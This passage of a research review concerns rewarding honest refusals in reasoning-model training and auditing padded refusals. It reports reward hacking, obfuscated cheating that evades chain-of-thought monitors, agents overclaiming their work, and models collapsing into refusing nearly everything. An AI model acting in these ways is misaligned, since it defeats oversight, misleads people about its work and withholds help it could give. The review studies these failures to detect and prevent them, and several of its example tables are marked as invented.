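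They also used Gemini to label moments when the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. These traces had 0.020 such moments per step, while the others had 0.045. The corresponding rates for GPT-OSS-120B were 0.053 and 0.096.

According to the abstract, these moments of reconsideration occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. The rates support only the weaker claim that they are about twice as common in responses where the model isn't confident throughout. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often shortly after a shift in the probe's prediction, but not on GPQA-Diamond.

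Backtracking is some evidence that a model was uncertain during a response, but poor evidence that a particular sentence changed its answer. It could become weaker evidence of uncertainty if training rewards length, because a model can easily make a response longer by adding words like "wait".

### Comparing commitment with what the trace has stated

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison at every step, using nine open models and seven sets of reasoning problems. They converted activations from each model's intermediate layers into word probabilities and counted the model as committed when the correct answer's probability passed 30%. They then checked whether the trace had already stated that answer. The two measures agreed on only 61.9% of steps on average, and agreement ranged from 4.4% to 91.6% across combinations of model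 and problem set.

In 58.0% of the mismatches Li and colleagues detected, the signal had stabilised but the model kept writing. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher when a trace was cut at one of these steps than when it was cut at a random step. Replacing the text of these steps left accuracy almost unchanged. They also found that the committed answer never changed during these steps, but this is weaker evidence, because they had selected the steps for showing little change in the same signal.

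When three language models classified the mismatches from the text alone, they put 82% of the cases in a different category. This is another reason not to rely on graders that read only the trace.

The measure tracks the probability of the correct answer, so it can't detect when a model commits to a wrong answer or to refusing. Detecting when it commits to refusing would require a probe that predicts whether the response will end in a refusal. Training the probe on both refusals and answers to the same problems would prevent it from succeeding just by recognising hard problems.

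### Counting deep-thinking tokens

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, measure effort by how many layers the model takes to settle on each token. They convert every layer's activations into word probabilities and find the first layer whose probabilities are close to the final layer's. If that layer is in roughly the last 15% of the stack (layer 31 or later in a 36-layer model), the token counts as a deep-thinking token.

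Researchers tested eight model settings on three maths competitions and GPQA-Diamond. They sorted responses into five groups by the share of deep-thinking tokens and compared the groups' accuracy. The correlation between this share and accuracy averaged 0.69, compared with −0.59 for the number of tokens and 0.61 for an existing measure of the model's confidence. The correlation was negative in two of the 32 combinations of model setting and benchmark, including −0.66 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking on AIME 2024.

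Some details suggest that this share could help detect padding. Connecting words often settled in early layers, while results after an equals sign settled in late ones. In one example, an answer settled in earlier layers when it was repeated than when it first appeared, so repeating it took less of this kind of effort.

Setting a minimum number of deep-thinking tokens would still reward length. Suppose a model writes 300 tokens of real work, 20% of them deep-thinking tokens, and then 1,800 tokens of filler, 5% of them deep-thinking tokens. The filler raises the number of deep-thinking tokens from 60 to 150 but lowers their share from 20% to about 7%. The share is the better measure here, but the experiments only linked it to correct answers. It is still unclear whether the share distinguishes serious failed attempts from padded ones.

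### Applying TRACE to refusals

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) introduces TRACE, which measures effort by how early a shortened reasoning trace earns the reward. The experimenter cuts a trace at several percentages of its length, forces the model to give answers at each cut and averages their rewards. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of average reward against the share of the trace kept. A high score means that the model could have earned the reward with little of its visible reasoning.

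Wang and colleagues tested this on models they had trained to exploit loopholes. In one maths setting, the problem's ID number was the correct answer. The models learned to copy it while writing traces that looked like ordinary solutions. Their TRACE scores rose because they could give the rewarded answer early. Trace length didn't reveal the cheating. The method flags a response when its score exceeds the model's average score before training.

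In one test with a small model, TRACE's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was close to 1.0 on maths and about 0.6 on coding. A language model that read the reasoning traces scored about 0.7 on maths and less than 0.1 on coding.

TRACE would miss padded refusals if used unchanged, because the model would get the reward only at the threshold k, even if it had given up early. The designer should remove the threshold from the scoring so that every refusal gets the same value, whatever its length.

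The table shows two invented refusals of 2,100 tokens each, with k = 2,000. Each cut scores 1 for a refusal that counts and 0 otherwise.

| Refusal | TRACE score with the threshold | TRACE score without the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Settled at token 300, then padded | 5% | 86% |
| Settled at token 1,800 after real attempts | 5% | 14% |

Both refusals look like hard work with the threshold, and the difference between them is clear only without it. The score still depends on total length, though. If the second model had written another 10,500 tokens after refusing at token 2,100, its score would also be 86%. A designer should therefore record the number of tokens before and after settlement along with the score.

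A similar formula in *Drop the Act* (2026) would miss padding in refusals on problems the model can't solve. It calculates the performative share of a trace as (T − c)/(T − 1), where T is the number of steps and c is the first step after which a forced answer is correct. If no forced answer is correct, the paper sets the share to zero by convention, but warns that this doesn't make the trace faithful. A padded refusal would therefore score zero. For refusals, the designer should redefine c as the point where the refusal is settled.

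These scores are safer for auditing than for training. Wang and colleagues expect that a model penalised for a high TRACE score would learn to cheat only at the end of its trace. A model that pads refusals might likewise learn to delay any sign of giving up.

### Finding where a refusal is settled

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment to this problem. The researchers gave five models 1,000 maths problems that had no valid answer, and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. In some failed responses, the model invented the missing information, while others ran to the limit of 10,000 tokens. The researchers stopped these traces at several points and asked the model for an answer. In more than half of the traces that had run to the limit, the model could correctly reply that it didn't know.

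A probe that distinguished answerable problems from unanswerable ones became more accurate as the reasoning progressed, and was over 80% accurate for most models by the end. Liu and colleagues also asked the models at each stop to explain why the question was unanswerable. Many explanations were right, but the models could tell from the request that the question had no answer.

Forced stops are harder to interpret on difficult problems that do have an answer. If an experimenter stops a model after 300 tokens and allows "I can't solve this" as a reply, the model may choose it only because it hasn't finished. For a baseline, the experimenter can apply the same stops to traces that later reached a correct answer. If the model refuses at token 300 in 85% of the traces that end in refusal and 80% of those that end in a correct answer, the forced refusals are almost no evidence of when it gave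 up.

Prefix resampling avoids this confusion because the model can keep working. One way to apply it is:

1. Choose problems that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers.
2. Cut traces that end in refusal at regular intervals, such as every 200 tokens. Remove any statement of the refusal from the text before the cut.
3. Sample ten free continuations from each cut, with the same token limit as in training. Record how many refuse and how many answer correctly.
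4. Take the settlement point as the first cut where at least nine of the ten refuse, provided that this remains true at every later cut.
5. Compare the result with forced stops in two wordings and with a probe.

This test takes a lot of compute. Cutting 200 traces at ten points each requires 20,000 continuations, so a designer might use text statistics to choose which refusals to test.

Problems that a model can't solve need a different test, because nearly every continuation will end in refusal, even if the model tries several methods first. The settlement point would be at the start of the trace, although the work was genuine. An experimenter could insert a correct and useful step from a known solution, then see whether the model goes on to solve the problem. A model that is still trying should benefit from the step more often than one that is only adding text. This test would extend the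 step-changing experiments to a case they did not cover.

### Separating early judgement, checking and padding

A model that settles on an answer early can be exercising good judgement. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that on 67% of questions, a forecasting model's immediate answer matched the answer it usually gave after reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on questions similar to the model's training data. A model that notices a missing premise straight away may have equally good grounds for refusing.

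But a model can also settle early on a mistake. In *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026), a model that answers questions about images had settled on its wrong answer by the midpoint of the trace in 33.8% of its errors. We therefore can't use the point at which a model settles to judge whether a refusal was justified. That still depends on the problem's solve rate.

Text written after the answer settles may also be a genuine check that found no error. Looking only at traces that end in refusal leaves out the checks that succeeded, because traces with successful checks end in an answer. Mo and colleagues found that in 736 of 1,500 maths traces, the model repeatedly gave the same forced answer before abandoning it. Of these traces, 84.2% ended correctly. In a separate test of a rule that stopped the model when 12 forced answers in a row agreed, 216 stops came before the model changed its answer.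 The rule prevented a correction in 155 of them and kept the model from losing a correct answer in only 16.

A fair test of checking would follow many traces that reach a provisional refusal, including those that later find an answer. Checking might also improve the explanation given with the refusal, which a test of outcomes alone would not detect.

Even if the later text is redundant, the effort threshold may not have caused it. The models that Liu and colleagues tested kept writing after they could recognise that a problem had no answer, and their experiment offered no reward for extra length. The control run with random payments, described earlier, can isolate the threshold's effect. The important measurement is how much text follows settlement when settlement comes early and when it comes late. Invented results might look like this:

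| Training run | Tokens after settlement at token 300 | Tokens after settlement at token 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Control, random payment | 400 | 450 |
| Threshold of 2,000 | 1,800 | 900 |
| Threshold of 4,000 | 3,800 | 2,900 |

In the control, the model writes about the same amount after settling whether it settles early or late, which looks like a habit. In the other runs, it writes just enough to reach the threshold, so it writes more after settling when it settles earlier. If that text also doesn't change outcomes or improve explanations, this pattern is strong evidence of padding.

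The pattern also distinguishes padding from GRPO's length bias, which can produce the same cluster of refusals just above k. In refusals shortened by that bias, the decision to refuse would be settled late in the reasoning, with little text after it.

If the prompt states the minimum, a designer can run a version of this test that takes less compute by changing the minimum on one trained model. If raising it from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens leads the model to try more methods, its answer should settle later and it should solve more problems. If the answer still settles at token 300 and only the text after that point grows, the model is writing to reach the minimum.

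## Auditing refusals by their text and their checkable results

Cutting a trace short or reading a model's activations requires access to the model, but an outside auditor may have only the problems and saved responses. With these, the auditor can look for signs of padding across many refusals and check whether a single refusal contains anything that took work to produce.

### Lengths that gather just above the threshold

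If a model pads its reasoning to reach an effort threshold, many of its refusals should end soon after the threshold. To test for this, the auditor runs the same problems before and after training with the threshold and counts the refusals by length. The counts below are invented and cover 1,000 refusals from each version of a model, with a threshold of 2,000 tokens.

| Length in tokens | Before training | After training | Expected after training if the old spread held |
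|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 440 | 80 | – |
| 1,000–1,999 | 330 | 130 | – |
| 2,000–2,499 | 90 | 560 | 309 |
| 2,500–2,999 | 60 | 130 | 206 |
| 3,000–3,999 | 50 | 65 | 172 |
| 4,000 or more | 30 | 35 | 103 |

After training, 790 refusals pass the 2,000-token threshold, up from 230. The designer wanted a rise like this, so it isn't suspicious in itself. But genuine extra work should end at many different lengths, because some problems offer more to try than others. Before training, 39% of the refusals above the threshold ended before 2,500 tokens. At that rate, about 309 of the 790 would end in that range, but 560 do, an excess of 251.

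Models don't count their tokens exactly, so the excess may spread over several hundred tokens. The auditor should try several bin widths.

GRPO's length bias can produce the same excess without any padding. Versions of the model saved during training can help distinguish length bias from padding. The bias is a plausible cause if refusals first grew to 5,000 tokens and then shrank to 2,100, but not if they grew from 900 to 2,100 and stopped there. A second run with a higher threshold, as described earlier, can show whether the excess changes with the threshold, but the auditor still has to check what the added text contains.

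Padding can also weaken the link between a refusal's length and the problem's difficulty. Before training, the median refusal might be 500 tokens on problems with one plausible method and 1,600 on problems with several. If the medians after training are 2,100 and 2,200, the model is writing about the same amount regardless of how many methods there are to try. This comparison works best on problems that have an answer, because when a hard question and an easy one both lack a premise, a good refusal may be no longer for the hard one.

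### Repeated and copied text

One simple measure of repetition is the share of a trace's n-grams (sequences of n consecutive words or tokens) that repeat an earlier one. If a trace contains 2,000 four-word sequences and only 1,400 are distinct, its repeat rate is 30%. *Crosslingual On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) uses n-grams with n from two to six, because short ones catch repeated phrases and longer ones catch repeated passages. Each sequence in a longer trace has more earlier text to match, so auditors should compare traces of similar length.

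*Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) describes a way to find loops by searching a trace for the nearest earlier occurrence of its last 64 characters. The distance between the two occurrences gives the length of a possible loop. This works for a model that was still looping when it reached its token limit, but a padded refusal ends with a statement that the model can't solve the problem. The auditor would have to remove that statement before running the search from several points in the trace.

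A model can also fill space by copying the problem. Copying text once won't raise the repeat rate, so the auditor needs a separate measure of overlap with the prompt. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) reports such a measure for seven reasoning models on long arithmetic problems. More copying was associated with longer traces and lower accuracy. All seven models copied more as the prompts grew, even though nothing in the test rewarded length.

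Honest work can be repetitive too. A model that eliminates 20 cases may write nearly the same sentence 20 times with one number changed. The repeat rate in the model's correct solutions to similar problems is therefore a better baseline than a fixed limit. Padding in fresh words barely raises the repeat rate, so this check can miss it.

These statistics take very little compute, so they are useful for choosing which refusals to read. They are riskier as part of the reward. *NPG-Muse* (2025) subtracts 1 from the reward whenever a fast detector finds repetition, but Cheng and colleagues trained a model that learned to repeat itself in ways their detector missed.

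### Results that a genuine attempt can leave behind

A refusal is more convincing when it contains a result that someone can check. The kind of result depends on why the model has no answer.

| Result in the refusal | How to check it | How a model could fake it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named missing premise | Compare it with a reference, or add the premise and see whether the problem becomes solvable | Name whatever is most often missing | A reference for each problem, or an extra attempt by a reliable solver |
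| A contradiction | Confirm that the problem contains both statements and that they conflict | Misquote one of the statements | Low for formal problems, a person's time for others |
| Eliminated cases | Run a program that tests each case | List cases that are obviously impossible | Writing the program |
| A partial result | Run tests, or substitute the result into the problem | Choose the easiest part, or alter the tests | A checker that the model can't alter |

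Suppose a puzzle asks for an order of five talks that satisfies several rules. There are 120 possible orders. A refusal might list 90 that break a rule, and a program could confirm all 90 almost instantly. But if one rule requires a certain talk to go first, that rule alone eliminates 96 orders, and the model could list 90 of them with little work. The auditor could instead count only eliminations among the remaining 24 orders, because ruling those out requires the other rules.

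Such a program takes little compute to run, but someone has to write one for each type of problem. Where no program can check the result, a person who needs five minutes to check each contradiction would take about 83 hours to check 1,000 refusals. A language model could do it faster, but Wang and colleagues warn that a flawed grader may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score.

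Checkable results can also make a model more likely to start a task. In the experiment with type errors, the model began a repair far more often when the prompt promised credit for each error fixed. However, a serious attempt at a hard problem may produce no checkable result, so the lack of one is weak evidence of padding.

### Rewarding a refusal for its explanation

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, built a reward around the first kind of result, a named missing premise. One of their questions asks for the value of x² + y without defining y. A good refusal should identify y as the problem, and a generic "I don't know" earns less. The reward depends on whether the question has an answer:

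| Response | Unanswerable question | Answerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal with the right explanation | 1 | −1 |
| Refusal with a wrong explanation or none | 0.3 | −1 |
| Correct answer | – | 1 |
| Any other answer | 0 | 0 |

Responses in the required format earned another point. The reward did not depend on length, so a padded explanation earned no more than a short one with the same content.

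During training, a small language model acted as the verifier, comparing each explanation with a reference and accepting or rejecting it. Liang and colleagues checked its decisions against those of o4-mini, a stronger model. On 174 explanations from the maths dataset used in training, o4-mini accepted 153 and the verifier accepted 61. o4-mini had rejected only 2 of those 61. The verifier therefore rarely accepted a bad explanation on this dataset, but many good ones earned a reward of 0.3 instead of 1.

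It was less strict on the broader test set, where it accepted 62 of the 179 explanations that o4-mini rejected. A designer who used the same verifier to train on other subjects could end up rewarding many more wrong explanations. (o4-mini can also be wrong, so these figures measure disagreement between two models.)

Liang and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 worked examples, then used GRPO. The table shows results on their own test set, including those for a version trained without the extra 0.7 reward for a correct explanation.

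| Measure | Original model | Worked examples only | GRPO without the explanation reward | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused unanswerable questions | 9.4% | 51.9% | 64.5% | 68.1% |
| Refused them with the right explanation | 0.6% | 37.0% | 50.2% | 55.1% |
| Correct on answerable questions | 48.8% | 55.4% | 55.9% | 57.2% |
| Refused answerable questions | 18.8% | 17.3% | 17.2% | 20.4% |

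The full method gave the right explanation on a larger share of unanswerable questions than DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, which did so on 46.5%. But the explanation reward contributed little, raising the share of refusals on unanswerable questions that had the right explanation from 78% to about 81%. The worked examples mattered much more. When Liang and colleagues left them out, the GRPO-trained model still refused 65.1% of unanswerable questions but gave the right explanation on only 8.5%.

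Responses grew slightly longer at the start of GRPO and then steadily shortened, while refusals and explanations improved. Rewarding a refusal's content can therefore work without making the refusal longer.

The method only works with questions labeled in advance as answerable or unanswerable, with a reason given for each unanswerable one. It also gives −1 for refusing any answerable question, even one far beyond the model's ability. Without that penalty, the model refused 36.2% of answerable questions. A designer who wants honest refusals on very hard problems would need another way to reward them.

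A model could also learn to guess the explanation. If it always named the most common missing premise and was right 20% of the time, it would receive an average reward of 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.44 on unanswerable questions, before the format reward. An auditor can test for this with pairs of questions. The model should stop refusing when the missing premise is restored, and its explanation should change when a different premise is removed.

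A model may correctly explain a refusal while showing little work. Yin (2026), in *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, trained a model to refuse when evidence didn't support a causal claim. Correct refusals rose from 25% to 100% of 40 test items, and each named the specific flaw, such as survivorship bias. But the model showed almost no active checking of numbers or calculations. It may have learned to recognise the flaws without such checks, which is a good basis for refusing. A named flaw is therefore evidence that a refusal is justified, but a poor measure of the effort that preceded it.

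An automatic grader can badly misjudge such refusals. Yin trained a control model on claims paired with the wrong answers, and it then refused 91.1% of well-formed claims. The automatic grader scored 56.2% of the control model's responses to flawed claims as correct, while two other model sessions that weren't told which model they were rating accepted only 5%.

### Asking the model what it did

An auditor can also ask a model to report its own effort, for example by listing the methods it tried and any text it added only for length. OpenAI's confession experiment, described earlier, trained a model to write such a report after its response. The report has its own reward, which matters because training would favour denying padding if the model lost its refusal reward by admitting it.

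Some evidence suggests that training a model to admit one kind of fault makes it more likely to admit others. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models to make factual errors and then admit them. When questioned, these models became more likely to reveal hidden objectives in sabotage tasks, even when the prompt pressed them to conceal those objectives. The experiment didn't cover padding, and a model that has learned to pad may not be able to describe what it is doing.

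Without such training, models' reports of their own work are often wrong. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files and compared each final report with the record of what the agent had opened. A file counted as covered if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. Even so, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of the incomplete runs, the agent either claimed full coverage in its report or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file.

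The same comparison would work for a refusal such as "I searched all ten archives and found nothing", because the search log lists the archives the agent opened, but not for "I considered every approach", because considering an approach leaves no record outside the trace.

Many reports make several claims, so a checker has to examine each one. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of 435 reports from real coding sessions. They built a detector that extracts the claims from a report and compares them with the agent's records. On 419 of the reports, it scored 93.06% on macro-F1, which averages performance on faithful and unfaithful reports. The same underlying model scored about 13 points lower when they gave it the same records and simply asked it to find unfaithful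 claims. A precise list of what to check therefore seems to help, although these reports mostly described finished work rather than refusals.

### Training against a monitor of the trace

A model sometimes writes its intentions openly in its reasoning trace, so a monitor, usually another language model, could look for statements such as "I can't solve this, but I need to write more". In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for two common coding cheats during the training of an OpenAI reasoning model. GPT-4o caught 95% of them when it could read both the trace and the actions, and 60% when it could see only the actions.

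Baker and colleagues trained another model that earned a reward only if its code passed the tests and its trace didn't trigger the monitor. At first, it solved more problems honestly and cheated no more than a model trained without the monitor. With more training, it still cheated at a significant rate, but the monitor caught almost none of it. The model discussed reasonable ways to fix the code in its traces, then changed the tests instead.

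Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reproduced this effect and partly reversed it in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They trained a model to evade a monitor until it was cheating in 86.3% of its responses and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. They then rewarded traces that made the model's output easier to predict, without using any monitor's verdicts, and limited how far the output for a given trace could change. Cheating fell to 26.6% of responses. The monitor still missed most of it, catching 37.4% while wrongly flagging 3.9% of honest responses.

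A penalty on length alone, meant to stop padding, could also make reasoning traces somewhat harder to audit. When Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces, a grader's rating of their completeness and readability fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on graduate-level science questions.

Small amounts of training pressure on reasoning traces may do little harm. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that graders had seen the traces in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI's tests found no clear loss in how well monitors could use the traces. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* largely agrees, and notes that the affected grader scored only 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training responses. But it adds that if a model mentioned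 a bad goal in 0.1% of those responses and lost reward each time, it might stop mentioning the goal without any change in the overall measurements. Open admissions of padding could be as rare and disappear the same way.

Other kinds of training can make traces more informative. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) report in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* that this sometimes happens early in ordinary training on checkable answers, but depends heavily on the training data. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) proposes rewarding traces that identify what influenced the answer. The highest reward goes to responses that show the targeted behaviour and disclose it. If applied unchanged to padding, this scheme would reward a model for padding and then admitting it.

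The evidence against training on a monitor's verdicts comes mostly from cheating on coding tasks, and the monitor in the clearest experiment read only the trace. A monitor that reads something else may stay accurate for longer. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a penalty based on the model's internal activations. It cut the share of passing solutions that cheated from 82–91% to 1–5% and remained accurate throughout training. But an auditor who has only the text can't use activations, and padding is easy to reword, so for this purpose a text monitor is safer outside the reward.

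### How false alarms limit a detector

Suppose 100 of 1,000 refusals are padded, and a detector catches 80% of the padded ones and wrongly flags 10% of the genuine ones. These figures are invented.

| | Padded | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |

More than half of the flagged refusals are genuine because genuine refusals outnumber padded ones nine to one. If 500 of the 1,000 refusals were padded, the same detector would flag 400 padded refusals and 50 genuine ones, so 89% of its flags would be correct. If only 10 were padded, it would flag 8 padded refusals and 99 genuine ones.

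A single flag is therefore poor grounds for calling a refusal padded, but the detector is still useful for an audit. A person who reads the 170 flagged refusals will find 80 of the 100 padded ones without reading the other 830. The total number of flags also gives an estimate of how common padding is:

share padded = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

If the detector flags 17% of refusals, this gives (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 10%. If it flags 31% of refusals from another training run, the estimate is 30%. The comparison is valid only if the detector's error rates are the same in both runs, so the auditor should measure them on hand-labelled refusals from each. With 100 padded examples, an observed catch rate of 80% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

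Suppose the reward uses the detector, so that a refusal past the threshold earns r = 0.3 if it isn't flagged and 0 if it is. A padded refusal then earns 0.06 on average and a genuine one earns 0.27, however common padding is. In the earlier example, with λ = 1, a 5% chance of a right answer and a 4% chance of a wrong one, padding earned slightly more than a genuine attempt. With the detector, a genuine attempt earns about 0.26 and padding earns 0.06.

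The 90 false alarms don't reverse the incentive on their own, but changes in the detector's error rates during training could. Padded refusals that the detector misses earn the full 0.3, so training reinforces whatever kind of padding it fails to catch. If the catch rate falls from 80% to 10%, padding earns 0.27 on average, again slightly more than trying.

A detector based on repetition will tend to wrongly flag long reasoning that carefully rules out similar cases, so a reward that uses it would discourage that reasoning in particular. If a designer puts a detector in the reward, the audit needs a different detector that training never uses, and new refusals labelled by people who don't know what either detector flagged.

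## Choosing a refusal reward that does not depend on length

A designer who can't reliably detect padding can stop rewarding effort altogether. Most of the methods below reward a refusal according to how likely the model is to solve the problem. A refusal of 300 tokens then gets the same reward as one of 3,000, so padding doesn't help. To discourage premature refusal, these methods make refusing less rewarding on problems the model can often solve.

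### Setting the reward from a measured solve rate

When a fixed reward of 0.05 led a model to refuse almost everything, every question carried the same reward. The alternative from Zhang and colleagues, called AWA-RL, gives each question its own. Before training on refusals, a version of the model that doesn't abstain attempts every training question. If p is its solve rate, counted as at least 0.05, the starting reward for refusing is:

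r = 1 − p^γ

The exponent γ, called the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. A smaller γ brings p^γ closer to 1, which lowers the refusal reward and encourages the model to attempt more questions.

| Solve rate p | Refusal reward, γ = 1 | Refusal reward, γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

A wrong answer earns 0, so an attempt earns p on average. With γ = 0.2, refusing the harder question earns 0.45 and attempting it earns 0.05, while refusing the easier question earns 0.13 and attempting it earns 0.5. Refusing and attempting earn the same when the solve rate is just under 25%, compared with 50% when γ = 1.

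The reward also depends on how often the model is currently refusing. The average of 1 − p^γ over a batch of questions serves as the expected refusal rate. If the model refuses more often than that, every refusal reward moves towards −1, and if it refuses less often, they move towards 1. Suppose half of a batch has a solve rate of 0.05 and half has 0.5. With γ = 0.2, the expected refusal rate is 29%, and the rewards change as follows (leaving out some smoothing and rounding):

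| Refusals in the batch | Reward for refusing at p = 0.05 | Reward for refusing at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 29% | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| 60% | −0.18 | −0.36 |

This correction probably helps to prevent collapse. In a group of only wrong answers and refusals, GRPO reinforces refusals equally for any positive reward. A negative reward ranks refusing below a wrong answer, so GRPO discourages it. In the example, the reward turns negative on the harder questions once the model refuses more than 51% of the batch. The first row shows the opposite risk, since a model that refuses too rarely earns 0.70 for refusing even on questions it solves half the time.

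Zhang and colleagues compared AWA-RL with fixed rewards on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Precision here is the share of the answers given that were correct.

| Starting model and refusal reward | Refused | Accuracy on all questions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, r = 0 | 1.7% | 0.493 | 0.500 |
| Original, r = 0.20 | 92.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Original, AWA-RL with γ = 0.2 | 24.6% | 0.459 | 0.591 |
| With worked examples, r = 0 | 1.2% | 0.552 | 0.559 |
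| With worked examples, r = 0.20 | 23.9% | 0.488 | 0.649 |
| With worked examples, AWA-RL with γ = 0.2 | 19.2% | 0.529 | 0.662 |

For the model that was first trained on worked examples, AWA-RL raised precision from 0.559 to 0.662, while accuracy fell from 0.552 to 0.529. Roughly one in eight of the extra refusals replaced a correct answer, compared with more than a quarter under the fixed reward of 0.20. With AWA-RL, the original model also avoided the collapse that every positive fixed reward had caused.

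The experiment provides less evidence about hopeless questions. Zhang and colleagues left out any training question that the model failed in every sample, because GRPO learns nothing from such questions under ordinary scoring. With a refusal reward, these questions would have provided a training signal, and they are the ones where refusing is most justified.

### Estimating the solve rate within the group

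GRPO already samples several responses to each problem, so a designer can estimate the solve rate from those. TIAR, the method from Pan and colleagues, starts with the usual rewards of 1, 0 and −1 and calculates the advantages as normal. It then adds this amount to each refusal's advantage:

1 − 2 × correct answers / (correct answers + wrong answers)

The adjustment is positive when most attempts fail and negative when most succeed. The table applies it to groups of eight.

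| Group | Refusal's advantage before | Adjustment | Refusal's advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five correct, one wrong, two refusals | −0.71 | −0.67 | −1.37 |
| One correct, five wrong, two refusals | +0.71 | +0.67 | +1.37 |
| Six wrong, two refusals | +1.73 | +1.00 | +2.73 |
| Eight refusals | none | none | none |

Adding the adjustment afterwards avoids the coupling problem described earlier. When Pan and colleagues changed the reward instead, accuracy fell from 67.07% to 66.31%. But TIAR strengthens the push towards refusing in groups with no correct answer, where early collapse starts. It also has no effect once every response is a refusal.

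The measured gains are small. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TIAR had a higher F1 score for abstention than the plain three-way reward on 17 of 31 datasets, and average accuracy was almost unchanged (72.6% against 72.7%). Each result comes from one training run of 20 steps. Multiplying the adjustment by 0.3 made results clearly worse than the full adjustment or none, which is hard to explain except as noise or unstable training.

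Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, compare the group's accuracy with a target that rises during training. Their method, UnsolvableRL, lets the model refuse in two ways. It can declare a problem unsolvable, which earns 1 if that is true and −0.5 if the problem has a solution. It can also say that the problem is beyond its capabilities, which earns:

s × (τ − β)

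β is the share of all responses in the group that are correct, τ is the target accuracy and s scales the reward. If s = 1 and three of 12 responses are correct, this refusal earns 0.15 when τ is 0.4 and 0.75 when τ is 1. Wrong answers earn 0.

Peng and colleagues raised τ from 0.4 towards 1.0 on a schedule of 400 steps. They argue that a fixed target would fail as the model improves, because accuracy would overtake it and refusals would then earn less than wrong answers. But β is specific to each problem, so a fixed target of 0.4 still rewards refusals on the problems that the model rarely solves. Their results for Qwen3-4B, on logic puzzles, mazes and competition maths, show little benefit from moving the target:

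| Version | Solvable problems correct | Unsolvable problems identified | Average of the two | Said "beyond my capabilities" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.4% | 38.8% | 41.1% | 5.9% |
| Fixed target of 0.4 | 66.1% | 90.6% | 78.4% | 4.4% |
| Rising target | 69.4% | 87.5% | 78.6% | 6.9% |

These figures also come from single runs. Neither trained version ever refused an AIME competition problem as beyond its capabilities, although both failed about 30% of the solvable ones. Most of the refusals were on two types of graph puzzle.

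Training more clearly improved the recognition of unsolvable problems, but this depended on including examples of them in the training data. When the researchers kept the −0.5 penalty but removed the unsolvable training problems, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B identified only 4.2% of unsolvable test problems, down from 41.7% before training.

UnsolvableRL doesn't measure effort, but its prompt reserves the capability refusal for cases where the model is "still confused after prolonged reasoning". Responses also grew longer during training, so removing length from the reward doesn't guarantee short responses.

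### Withholding the reward while the model is learning

BAPO, the delayed reward from Liu and colleagues, gives 0.5 for a refusal when no response in the group is correct. In a run with a 14-billion-parameter model, refusals fell from about 20% to 5% over the first 60 steps as the model learned to search. Refusals rose above 25% once the reward applied more widely.

The condition matters as well as the delay. When Liu and colleagues instead gave every refusal a reward of 0.5, Qwen2.5-3B refused 53.1% of questions, compared with 16.8% under BAPO, and answered only 30.6% correctly.

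To check whether the refusals were justified, they gave the refused questions to a similar model trained only to answer correctly. That model failed all five attempts on about 75% to 77% of the questions. So about a quarter of the refusals were on questions that a similar model could sometimes solve. Not all of these refusals were premature, because a model that solves a question once in five attempts can't reliably solve it in one.

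When a group of eight responses contains neither a correct answer nor a refusal, BAPO samples up to two more times. This takes more compute but gives the refusal reward more to reinforce. BAPO also needs a validation set to decide when to end the delay.

*REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a harsher version of the same condition. A refusal earns 1 if none of 16 responses is correct and −1 if any of them is. If a model solves a problem one time in twenty, a group of one refusal and 15 attempts has a 54% chance of containing a correct answer. The same refusal would therefore earn 1 in some groups and −1 in others by chance. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate depends on the current model and the number of samples, and that larger groups require more computation.

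### Turning failed attempts into refusals

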